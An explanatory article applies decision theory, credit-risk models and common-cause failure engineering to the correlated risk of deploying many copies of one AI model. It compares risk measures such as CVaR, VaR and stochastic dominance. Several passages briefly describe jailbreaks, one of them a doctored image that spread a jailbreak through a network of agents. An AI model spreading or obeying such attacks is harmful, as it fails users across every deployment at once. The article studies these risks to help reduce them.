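# Choosing between uncertain options when repeated outcomes are correlated

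## One choice, many deployments

Decision theory studies how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. In the simplest problems, one choice leads to one result, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. Many practical choices lead to many results. A carmaker chooses a brake design once and then fits it to every car it sells. A company that develops AI models decides which model to release, and its customers then run many thousands of copies. If the results are independent, good and bad luck mostly cancel out and the total is easy to predict. But if the results share a cause, they can all turn out badly together, and the option that looks best for a single use can produce by far the worst total.

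An option is something the chooser can do, such as releasing a particular model, and an outcome is the result. When the outcome is a loss, it is often enough to record a failure as 1 and no failure as 0. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a 2% chance of a loss of 1 has an expected value of 0.02. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance between the outcome and its expected value, which is p(1 − p) for a failure with probability p. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two outcomes move together. In the cases that matter here, the correlation between two uses of the same option ranges from 0 (independent) to 1 (always identical).

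A deployment is one use of an option that yields one uncertain outcome, such as one copy of a model doing one job. The AI literature often uses the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, defines deployment in its glossary as the process of putting a system into operational use (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In that sense, a company deploys a model once. The narrow sense works better for adding up losses. A company that releases one model for a thousand jobs makes one choice and has a thousand deployments, and the total loss is the sum of the losses over all of them.

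A training recipe is the data, code and settings from which a developer trains a model. A training run is one execution of that recipe, with its own random draws, and it produces one model, so the same recipe can produce different models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares small language models from three training runs on each of 25 bodies of text. The three runs differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of its training data. The researchers gave all the models the same safety training, but models from different runs were still vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse). Even when the researchers repeated a run with the same seed on other machines, the new model was barely more similar to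 the original than a model trained with a different seed.

### Models X and Y

Suppose a developer has to pick one of two models for 1,000 similar deployments, and all failures are equally bad. Model X fails in each deployment with probability 2%, independently of the rest. Model Y has a 1% chance of having a hidden flaw from training. If it has the flaw, it fails in every deployment; otherwise, it never fails.

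| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in one deployment | 2% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 deployments | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures at all | about 2 in a billion | 99% |
| Chance of more than 100 failures | practically nil | 1% |
| Correlation ρ between two deployments | 0 | 1 |

X has no advantage for a customer who will only run one copy, because Y fails half as often and has a lower variance (0.0099 against 0.0196). Across 1,000 deployments, Y still has the lower expected total, at 10 failures against 20, but its total varies far more. X's total falls between 7 and 33 failures in more than 99% of cases, while Y's is either 0 or 1,000. Whether ten fewer failures on average are worth a 1% chance of losing every deployment depends on how the developer scores risk, and reasonable criteria give different answers.

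The correlations in the table follow from a short formula. If p is the chance that one deployment fails and p₂ the chance that two given deployments both fail, then

ρ = (p₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

For X, the probability that two deployments both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, which is p², so ρ is 0. For Y, if one deployment fails, the other does too, so p₂ equals p and ρ is 1.

Suppose the developer instead trained Y afresh for each deployment, and each of the 1,000 resulting models had its own independent 1% chance of the flaw. No individual's odds would change, but the total number of failures would now be close to 10, and Y would beat X on nearly any criterion. The problem with Y therefore comes from using the result of a single training run in all 1,000 deployments, not from the probability of failure.

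Failure rates alone cannot show the difference, but they are roughly what evaluators look at. Y easily passes standard evaluation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, points out that such evaluation tests whether a single deployment improves on a baseline.

The example is deliberately extreme. A real flaw would rarely make every deployment fail, and a model without the flaw would still fail sometimes, so actual correlations lie somewhere between X's and Y's.

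### Where the luck comes in

Chance affects the outcome at three points, one of which is training. A developer chooses a training recipe, but chance helps determine which model the run produces, and every copy shares that model's peculiarities. All of Y's risk comes from training, so it is resolved before the first customer uses the model.

After release, conditions can change for all deployments at once. Someone publishes a new jailbreak, or a service on which every copy relies goes down. Lenders know this kind of luck well, because a recession makes all their borrowers shakier in the same year. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, gives yearly default rates for the companies that the rating agency Moody's considered risky. The average was 0.93% from 1950 to 1979 and 4.16% from 1980 to 2023. (The average number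 of such companies grew about sevenfold between the two periods, so a change in who was on the list may explain part of the rise.)

The rest of the risk comes from chance in each individual case, and all of X's risk is of this kind. Some users phrase their requests awkwardly. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses to every prompt from every model to estimate how often each model refused or complied.

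Only chance in the single case averages out as the number of deployments grows. The luck of training and the luck of conditions are both common factors, meaning uncertain quantities that affect many deployments at once. The usual way to handle a common factor, as in the credit models that Mori compares, is to treat the outcomes as independent once its value is given. Y fits this trivially, because the flaw alone determines whether every deployment fails or none does. Common factors can also combine. For example, a flaw may be harmless in every copy for months, until somebody finds a prompt that triggers it and shares that prompt with others.

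Engineers have an older way of dividing up uncertainty, by whether it can be reduced, which is separate from whether deployments share it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. Y's flaw looks epistemic, since it is a fact about a finished model and good tests might reveal it, while the randomness in a single answer looks aleatory. But an aleatory uncertainty can also be shared. Next year's recession may be impossible for anyone to predict, and it still hits every borrower together. Whether an uncertainty can be reduced matters when deciding how much to spend on testing before release, but its effect on the total depends on whether the deployments share it.

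### Shared flaws, contagion and correlated choices

Y's flaw can cause what safety engineers call a common cause failure, which the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines for power plants as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". A plant with two identical backup pumps is less safe than it looks if both pumps have the same valve defect. Similarly, a flaw in an AI model is present in every deployment, so the deployments tend to fail together even if the copies never interact.

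In contagion, one failure causes another through a connection between deployments, as when an agent passes a corrupted file to another agent that relies on it. Davis and Lo's model of corporate default, one of those that Mori tests, describes this mechanism mathematically. Some companies first fail on their own. Each of these then causes any given survivor to fail with probability q, so after k initial failures a survivor fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If the deployments of model X are connected in this way, with 20 initial failures and a q of one in a thousand, each of the other 980 fails with a probability of about 2%. This adds about 19 failures on average and nearly doubles the total, without any change to X itself.

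Both mechanisms occur among AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and tested after each round how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, as each version inherited the errors of the last. They also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image spread a jailbreak through a network of up to a million agents. If such agents all run on one model, contagion and a shared flaw combine, because the image spreads from agent to agent and every agent it reaches has the same weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes the two by origin. Conformity arises while agents interact, whereas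 the weaknesses of a shared base model come with the system's specification, before the agents interact.

Correlated choices can cause harm even when no system malfunctions, because a choice that is sensible for one system may be harmful when all of them make it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the example of several banks that rely on the same model and so inadvertently make similar choices, which can destabilise a market. In the Flash Crash of 2010, an early case that did not involve language models, trading algorithms built on similar rules of thumb moved together and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

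Loan applicants face the same pattern. An applicant whom one bank turns down will normally try another, but as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, this protects people much less when the banks' errors are correlated. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning it because of that analogy, and questions whether it raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. That caution seems fair. A thousand copies of Y failing at once is bad, but agreement among a thousand systems may be harmless, or even what people want from consistent decisions.

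The best evidence on how easily these mechanisms can be told apart afterwards comes from corporate bankruptcies, which arrive in clusters. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) lists three explanations for the clusters. Companies face the same economic conditions. One collapse can directly cause others, as when the Penn Central railway failed in 1970. And one collapse can expose a weakness that other companies may have had all along, as when the failures of Enron and WorldCom brought accounting irregularities to light. *Model risk on credit risk* (2015) calls this last explanation the "Enron effect" and notes that Enron most likely had no direct links to the companies that people then began to distrust. Of the three, the Enron effect is the closest to a shared flaw, because the developer learns from the first failure of a copy of Y that all the other copies will fail too, though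 the first failure doesn't cause the rest.

It has proved hard to determine which explanation holds. Das and colleagues followed 2,770 US companies, 495 of which defaulted between 1979 and 2004, and found more clustering than the measurable common conditions in their model could explain, though they grant that a condition they left out might explain part of the excess. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, also allowed for hidden common factors and still found that contagion played a significant part. Mori had only 104 yearly totals, and a model with only a common factor fitted them better than either of two models with only contagion. Adding contagion of the Davis and Lo kind to changing conditions substantially improved the fit for risky companies, but the evidence for safe ones remained weak. Mori also warns that the common-factor model's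 good fit does not prove that a common factor is the true cause, because quite different mechanisms can generate very similar totals.

A developer who knows only how many deployments failed cannot tell why they failed together, and the remedy depends on the cause. Cutting the connections between copies stops failures from spreading but does not fix a flaw that every copy already contains.

### Why the question arises for AI models

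Software is unusually cheap to copy. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the vast cost of training a leading model over millions of instances, and that this cost also keeps the number of leading models small. Many buyers therefore end up with the same few products. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models already underpins applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which together affect billions of people. They call these models single points of failure because a fault in one can carry over into every application that depends on it.

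Buying from a different supplier may not fully solve the problem either. Bengio and colleagues add that models from separate developers seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. A customer who runs half of the 1,000 deployments on one company's model and half on another's could therefore have fewer than two independent chances.

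## How a shared cause changes the total

For two deployments, an option with a correlation of 0.05 is almost as safe as one with independent deployments, like model X. It is much less safe for a thousand, because the number of correlated pairs grows much faster than the number of deployments.

### The variance of the total

Suppose an option has N deployments, each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. The covariance of two outcomes is their correlation times their two standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance), which here comes to ρσ². There are N variances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

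variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 deployments, the variance of the total is the sum of 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances, so a correlation of just 0.001 almost doubles it. If some pairs are more closely correlated than others, the formula still holds when ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

Dividing the total by N gives the average outcome, which for failures counted as 1 is the share of deployments that fail. Its variance is

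ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Only the second term shrinks as N grows, so the variance of the average falls toward ρσ² but never below it. In lending, the variance of the share of loans that default has the same kind of lower limit. Van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, writes it as a weighted average of the variance of a single loan, with weight 1/N, and the variance that remains in an infinitely large portfolio, with weight 1 − 1/N.

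The effective number of deployments is the number of independent deployments whose average would have the same variance. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ, however large N becomes.

If 1,000 deployments each fail with probability 1%, the variance of each outcome, σ², is 0.0099 and the expected number of failures is 10. If the deployments are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.1 failures. If the correlation between each pair, ρ, is 0.05, the variance of the total is about 51 times as large and the standard deviation rises to about 22.5. The effective number of independent deployments is then just under 20.

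| Deployments | Effective number at ρ = 0.05 | Standard deviation of the share that fails | The same if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 2.2% | 0.01% |

The first hundred deployments provide most of the benefit of averaging. Someone who expects the failure rate across a million deployments to be very predictable underestimates its uncertainty by a factor of more than 200.

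The effective number matches only the variance, so it can't be used to work out the chance of no failures. Twenty independent deployments with a 1% failure rate would have an 82% chance of no failures. A thousand correlated deployments with the same failure rate and an effective number of 20 may have a 47% chance of no failures or almost no chance, depending on what makes them fail together.

### A hidden failure rate

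A theorem by Bruno de Finetti gives a general way to describe correlated deployments. It applies when outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of failures depends only on how many deployments fail, not on which ones. This is a reasonable assumption for copies of one model doing similar jobs, if the developer has no reason to think one copy is more likely to fail than another.

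According to the theorem, exchangeable successes and failures behave as if a hidden failure rate Q were drawn at random once, and every deployment then failed independently with probability Q. Q need not exist as a physical quantity. The theorem doesn't specify how likely each value of Q is, and models of correlated failure differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to those values.

Strictly, the theorem requires a sequence that could go on forever. If a manager hands one faulty laptop and nine good ones to ten employees at random, the ten outcomes are exchangeable, but no hidden rate can produce them, because each failure makes the others less likely. This exception hardly matters for a model that a developer could copy without limit. Change over time is a bigger problem. If someone publishes a jailbreak in June, deployments in May and July are not exchangeable, and one hidden rate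 cannot describe both months.

Once there is a hidden rate, the law of total variance splits the variance of the total in two:

variance of the total = N × E[Q(1 − Q)] + N² × Var(Q),

where E means the expected value and Var the variance. The first term is the ordinary luck that remains when Q is known, and the second comes from not knowing Q. In the example with ρ = 0.05, they are 9.4 and 495, so 98% of the variance comes from the hidden rate. Better information about individual jobs would hardly narrow the range of totals, whereas better information about Q would narrow it enormously.

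Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, show that the covariance of two outcomes in such a model is the variance of Q. Dividing this variance by p(1 − p) gives ρ, which is 0 if Q always has the same value, as with model X, and 1 if Q can only be 0 or 1, as with model Y. In the example, Q has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2.2%. Since a failure rate cannot be negative, many distributions with this mean and standard deviation put Q well below 1% most of the time and far above it occasionally.

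Frey and McNeil also show that in very large portfolios, the share of loans that default settles at the realized value of Q. The worst totals therefore grow in proportion to the size of the portfolio, and their likelihood depends on the upper end of the distribution of Q. The three families of models below make different assumptions about that upper end.

### The beta-binomial model

The simplest smooth model gives Q a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean of Q is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two outcomes, ρ, is 1/(a + b + 1), so the failure rate and ρ determine a and b. For example, a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.05 require a + b = 19, so a is 0.19 and b is 18.81. The number of failures then follows the beta-binomial distribution, which has an exact formula.

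In this model, after k failures in n deployments, the probability that the next deployment fails is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Here it starts at 1%. It rises to about 6% after one failure in one deployment, and to about 10% after two failures in two. A hundred deployments without a failure would instead lower it to 0.16%.

In this example, the chance of no failures in 1,000 deployments is 47%, compared with 0.004% if the deployments were independent. The expected total is still 10, so the occasional bad draws must produce many more failures. The chance of more than 100 failures is about 1.3%.

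This statistical model is limited because two numbers fix the whole curve. With these parameters, the density falls steadily from 0 to 1, so it cannot represent a developer's belief that a model is probably fine but has a small chance of failing everywhere. That belief would require a separate bump near Q = 1. Under the learning rule, a long clean record also counts as strong evidence that Q is low, but that inference fails if the model has a flaw whose trigger has not yet appeared.

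### The one-factor threshold model

Banks usually reach a hidden rate by another route, which Oldřich Vasicek introduced for loan portfolios in 1987. Each borrower has a score made of a shared part and a private part:

score = √r × F + √(1 − r) × e.

F stands for the state of the economy and e for the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and every borrower has an independent e. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the overall default rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

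The hidden rate then follows from F. In van der Burgt's notation, Φ is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below a given value, and

Q = Φ((threshold − √r × F) / √(1 − r)).

If the failure rate is 1% and ρ is 0.05, r is about 0.31. Q is then 0.25% in an average year, when F is 0. It rises to about 7% in a year two standard deviations worse than average, and to about 22% in a year three standard deviations worse.

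The r in the formula is the correlation between the scores, which is usually much higher than ρ, the correlation between the outcomes. Credit researchers often write ρ for both, so it is easy to put the wrong one into the variance formula. Rare failures can have a strong common cause and still have a tiny ρ. Van der Burgt lists figures that let us calculate the difference. For loans with a 1% default rate, the Basel international banking rules assume a score correlation of 0.193, which gives an outcome correlation of about 0.023. For loans with a 0.1% default rate, they assume a higher score correlation, 0.234, but the outcome correlation is only 0.008.

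The model's main output is a bad-case failure rate. The Basel rules use the rate that a very large portfolio would exceed only once in a thousand cases, which is 14% for loans with a 1% default rate and a score correlation of 0.193. Because the formula assumes a very large portfolio, van der Burgt compared it with 500,000 simulated outcomes for portfolios of 2 to 2,000 borrowers. Correcting for size mattered for the capital requirement only in portfolios with fewer than about 100 borrowers.

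The choice of r matters far more. *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, a proposal for checking banks' default estimates, gives 0.24 as the highest value in the Basel II rules but describes 0.05 as appropriate for Germany. With a default rate of 1%, the bad-case rate is 17.6% when r is 0.24 and 4.7% when r is 0.05. A developer who applied this model to AI deployments would have no comparable record for choosing r, and so no good reason to prefer either result.

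The model also assumes that r stays constant, whereas *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) lets the correlation vary randomly over time. A drifting default rate can also look like correlation, as *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (2026) argues. For example, Mori reports Moody's average default rates of 0.93% in one period and 4.16% in the next. An analyst who pooled the two periods with equal weight would find a ρ of about 0.01 even if the defaults within each period were independent.

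The assumption that F follows a bell curve is perhaps the most doubtful. Frey and McNeil discuss an alternative in which a second shared shock scales every borrower's score at once, so that the scores follow a t distribution. This model tends to produce many more joint defaults than the standard model with the same correlation between scores. The comparison slightly disadvantages the standard model, because the correlation between outcomes is higher in the alternative even though the score correlation is the same. But a bank that estimates only the score correlation would not notice the difference.

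### Common-cause models in engineering

For redundant equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* separates the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the components share that exposes them all to that cause. Examples include the same design, software, maintenance staff and location. Copies of one AI model have the same design and software, so they are about as tightly coupled as software can be.

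The most widely used model of this kind is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Its inputs are a component's failure rate λ and the fraction β of its failures that come from events that disable the whole group (β is unrelated to the beta distribution). Each component then fails on its own at rate (1 − β)λ, and the whole group fails at rate βλ.

Engineers often get β from a checklist. The 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. These values are for equipment that engineers have tried to keep separate. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, note that β is larger when components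 share their environment, design or maintenance, so the usual range may be too low for identical copies of a model.

For a single batch of deployments, the beta-factor idea can be expressed as a hidden failure rate with two possible values. Suppose a shared cause has a 0.05% chance of making all 1,000 deployments fail, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability 0.95%. The overall failure rate is about 1% and ρ is about 0.05, as before. The shared cause accounts for about 5% of each deployment's failure probability, so β is also about 0.05.

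The model does not cover shared causes that affect only some of the components. A more general model by Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin does. *Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) describes the version with two components. Each component has its own random failure time, a shock that destroys both arrives at another random time, and a component fails at whichever comes first. If the individual failures arrive at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and the shock at rate λ₀, the correlation between the two lifetimes is λ₀/(λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂). The general version has a separate shock for every possible subset of components, so 30 components would require more than a billion rates, too many to estimate.

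In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at random, and each shock has the same probability of disabling each component, independently of the others. Rausand and Lundteigen apply the model to a safety system with three identical channels that works as long as one channel does. Each channel fails on its own five times per million hours, shocks arrive ten times per million hours, and a shock disables each channel with probability 20%. Only 0.8% of shocks disable all three channels. Even so, if engineers test the system once a year, shocks account for about 94% of the probability that it fails when needed.

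Estimating the shock rate is hard because the count must include shocks that did no damage. The alpha-factor model avoids shocks and instead records what fraction of failure events involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, but data are still scarce. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about common causes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead to overestimates of the danger as well as underestimates.

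Large systems may have several layers of common causes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) gives each group of similar components its own β, so one component can belong to several groups. The same method would suit a developer whose deployments all share one model, while some also share a search tool or a set of instructions.

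### Why ρ does not fix the chance of mass failure

The three models can all have a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.05, in which case they have the same expected total and standard deviation. The table compares these models and the independent case for 1,000 deployments. "Single shared cause" refers to the two-valued beta-factor example.

| | Independent | Beta-binomial | One-factor threshold | Single shared cause |
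|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.004% | 47% | 29% | 0.007% |
| Chance of more than 100 | practically nil | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Total that only 1 case in 1,000 exceeds | 21 | about 200 | about 240 | 21 |
| Chance of more than 500 | practically nil | below 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 60,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

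More than half of the deployments failing is over 5,000 times as likely under the single shared cause as under the beta-binomial model. But the single shared cause is by far the least likely of the three models to produce more than 100 failures. Which model is most dangerous depends on whether the developer is more worried about a bad year or about losing every deployment.

The single shared cause can also look harmless, because in 1,999 cases out of 2,000 its totals are almost indistinguishable from those of independent deployments. The total exceeded in only one case in a thousand is almost the same too. A safety rule based on that figure would miss the disaster completely, while a measure that averages over the worst cases, such as CVaR, would include it.

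The models' results can differ this much because ρ only describes pairs. Together, ρ and the failure rate determine the chance that two given deployments both fail, which is about 6 in 10,000 in all three models. The chance that k given deployments all fail is the expected value of Qᵏ, which ρ and the failure rate do not determine for k above 2. For three given deployments, that chance is about 6 in 100,000 in the beta-binomial model and about 50 in 100,000 in the model with a single shared cause.

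Frey and McNeil concluded that the exact form of Q's distribution matters little in practice. They compared four smooth distributions with the same default rate and the same ρ, and found that they diverged only beyond about the 99th percentile. The table partly supports this conclusion, since the 99th percentile is about 110 failures in both the beta-binomial and the threshold model. A lender that mainly worries about ordinary bad years can reasonably focus on estimating the default rate and ρ.

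But the argument depends on Q having a smooth distribution, and a hidden flaw in a trained model may not give it one. A flaw that is either in every copy or in none gives Q two separate clusters of values, and the case of a single shared cause shows how much difference that makes. The argument is also weaker for someone who cares about events rarer than one in a hundred, as a developer releasing a model to millions of people probably should.

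Lagos and Ávila find similar disagreement among models of equipment. They set six common-cause models to the same β for every pair of components and calculated how many of 30 components fail together, on average, at the first failure. The averages range from 1.05 to 1.91 with a β of 5%, and from 1.94 to 15 with a β of 50%. The model in which a shock destroys every component has the lowest average at both values, because most of its first failures involve a single component. But at a β of 5%, its first failure has about a 1 in 570 chance of destroying all 30, while that chance is practically zero in the binomial failure rate model, which has the highest average.

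Past totals are unlikely to show which model applies. If a shared flaw makes every copy fail in one release out of 2,000, a developer who watches hundreds of releases will probably never see it happen. A single release can provide evidence about the mechanism, such as whether the same prompt defeats every copy.

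## Scoring expected result and risk together

Model Y causes half as many failures as model X on average, but it can fail in all 1,000 deployments at once. To choose between them, a developer has to decide how many extra failures to accept, on average, for a more predictable total. A mean-risk criterion makes this trade-off explicit by combining the expected total with a separate measure of risk. In the formulas below, L is the total loss, μ is its expected value and σ is its standard deviation. A lower score is better.

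### The criteria

Harry Markowitz introduced the mean-variance criterion in 1952 for choosing investments. For losses, it is

score = μ + λσ²,

where the chooser sets the weight λ, and a higher λ means a stronger aversion to risk. Because variance comes in squared units, a λ that makes sense for a count of failures would make no sense for the same losses in dollars. The mean-standard-deviation criterion avoids this problem:

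score = μ + λσ.

Both criteria count an unexpectedly good total as risk, just like an unexpectedly bad one. In 1959, Markowitz himself suggested looking only at the bad side, which is what semideviations do:

absolute semideviation = E[max(L − μ, 0)]

standard semideviation = √E[max(L − μ, 0)²].

A mean-semideviation criterion adds λ times a semideviation to the mean loss μ. One version of the semideviation is the average amount by which the loss exceeds its mean, with better-than-average cases counted as zero. The other squares each excess before averaging, so it gives large excesses more weight. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) describes a much larger family of such criteria, in which decision makers can tailor the penalty for bad deviations to their own objectives.

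Value-at-risk (VaR) looks at a single point of the distribution. The 95% VaR is the smallest amount t for which

P(L ≤ t) ≥ 0.95.

For Y this is 0, because Y causes no failures in 99% of cases. VaR does not measure how bad the remaining cases are.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or whatever share the chooser picks. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a technique that calculates VaR and minimises CVaR in one step. It rests on the formula

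CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / 0.05,

in which VaR is a value of t that achieves the minimum. For Y, the best t is 0, and the formula gives 10/0.05 = 200. A direct count agrees, since Y's worst 5% of cases consist of 1% with 1,000 failures and 4% with none.

Careless definitions of CVaR give badly wrong values for an option like Y. The average loss is 10 over all cases with a loss of at least the VaR, but 1,000 over all cases with a loss above it. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the measure to losses that come in jumps, as they do here. A developer can also apply CVaR to randomness in training alone, by looking at the worst models that a recipe might produce.

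Expected utility has no separate term for risk. The chooser assigns a utility to every possible total and picks the option with the highest expected utility. As Foellmer and Weber explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, anyone whose preferences satisfy the classical axioms of rationality, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to Savage, chooses as if they were doing this. Risk aversion corresponds to a concave utility function, under which each additional failure hurts more than the one before. A common example is the exponential utility −e^(aL), where a higher a means more risk aversion. Its certainty equivalent, the sure loss that the chooser would find exactly as bad as the uncertain one, is

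certainty equivalent = ln(E[e^(aL)]) / a.

When aL is small, this is close to μ + aσ²/2, so mean-variance with λ = a/2 approximates exponential utility for small risks.

### Dominance

Some comparisons do not depend on how much anyone dislikes risk. Option A first-order dominates option B if A's loss is no more likely than B's to exceed t for every amount t, and less likely to exceed t for at least one. Everyone who wants smaller losses should then choose A, "no matter how risk-averse or risk-seeking they are" (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński 1999, *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*). In a single deployment, Y first-order dominates X because Y has a 1% chance of failing and X has a 2% chance.

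Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. A second-order dominates B if its expected loss in excess of t, E[max(L − t, 0)], is no greater than B's for every t and smaller for some t. Everyone who wants smaller losses and is averse to risk should then choose A. For example, a certain loss of 5 failures second-order dominates Y's total in 1,000 deployments, because it is lower on average and has no spread. It does not first-order dominate Y's total, because Y usually causes no failures. Someone who likes risk might therefore prefer Y.

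Neither kind of dominance holds between X and Y once there is a second deployment. Y still has the lower expected total, at 0.02 failures against 0.04, but it has a 1% chance of failing in both deployments, compared with 0.04% for X. The same conflict remains for any larger number of deployments, so risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about which model to release.

A good criterion should at least never choose a dominated option, but mean-variance sometimes does. In an example from Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's paper, one gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The first is clearly better. It has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, while the second has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. For gains, the criterion subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. With λ = 1/2, the first gamble scores 0 and the second scores 0.5, so the criterion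 chooses the worse gamble because it counts the chance of a larger prize as risk.

Semideviations avoid this if their weight λ is at most 1. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that if A second-order dominates B, A's semideviation can exceed B's by at most the difference between their means. The difference in means therefore always covers any extra penalty, so B can never score strictly better than A. This holds for both semideviations and any distribution for which they exist, but it can fail when λ is above 1. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) extended the result to semideviations of higher degree.

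Options with the same score can differ greatly in risk. In one of Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's examples, one option yields +20 or −20 with equal probability, while another yields +1,000 or −1,000 with probability 1% each and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 0 and an absolute semideviation of 10, although the ±20 option second-order dominates the other. Their standard semideviations differ clearly, at about 14 and 100. When two options tie, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend choosing the one with the smaller standard deviation.

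The standard deviation has a weaker guarantee. For symmetric distributions, any λ below 1 is safe. For other distributions with a best possible outcome, the limit is 1/h, where h is the largest number of standard deviations between an option's mean and its best possible outcome. In 1,000 deployments, the best possible total is zero failures, which is about 4.5 standard deviations better than X's mean and 0.1 better than Y's. Comparing X and Y is therefore safe for λ up to about 1/4.5, or 0.22.

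No weight on variance is safe for all distributions. If two options have the same mean, the dominant one always has the smaller variance, so the problem arises only when means differ. This helps explain why mean-variance has worked fairly well for investors. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a comparison by Porter and Gaumnitz of more than 900 portfolios of randomly selected securities, in which mean-variance and second-order dominance led to similar choices. The main difference was that mean-variance kept some portfolios with low returns and low variance that dominance ruled out. But a diversified portfolio's returns are much closer to symmetric than Y's total, so the success of mean-variance in finance is weak evidence that it would work for choosing between models with rare shared flaws.

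*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023), which uses criteria of this kind to rank language models, notes that combining the mean with VaR is consistent only with first-order dominance. The 95% VaR is 5 for the certain loss of 5 failures and 0 for Y's total, so a risk-averse person relying on it would choose Y, the dominated option. CVaR respects second-order dominance at every level. Expected utility does too if the utility function is concave and falls as losses rise.

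### Coherence

Another way to judge a measure of risk is to check it against the properties it ought to have. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. Adding a sure loss of c should raise the measured risk by c. An option whose loss can never exceed another's should not have a higher measured risk. Doubling every loss should double the risk. Finally, the risk of two positions held together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

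VaR has the other three properties but is not subadditive. Suppose the developer trains Y ten times, each run with an independent 1% chance of the flaw, and uses each resulting model in 100 deployments. Each batch of 100 has a 95% VaR of 0. But the chance that at least one of the ten models has the flaw is about 9.6%, so the VaR of the total is 100. A developer who went by VaR would prefer a single training run for all 1,000 deployments, which has a VaR of 0. By CVaR, ten runs are better, which is the sensible answer, because CVaR is 200 with one run and about 109 with ten. Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, warned that using VaR can discourage diversification.

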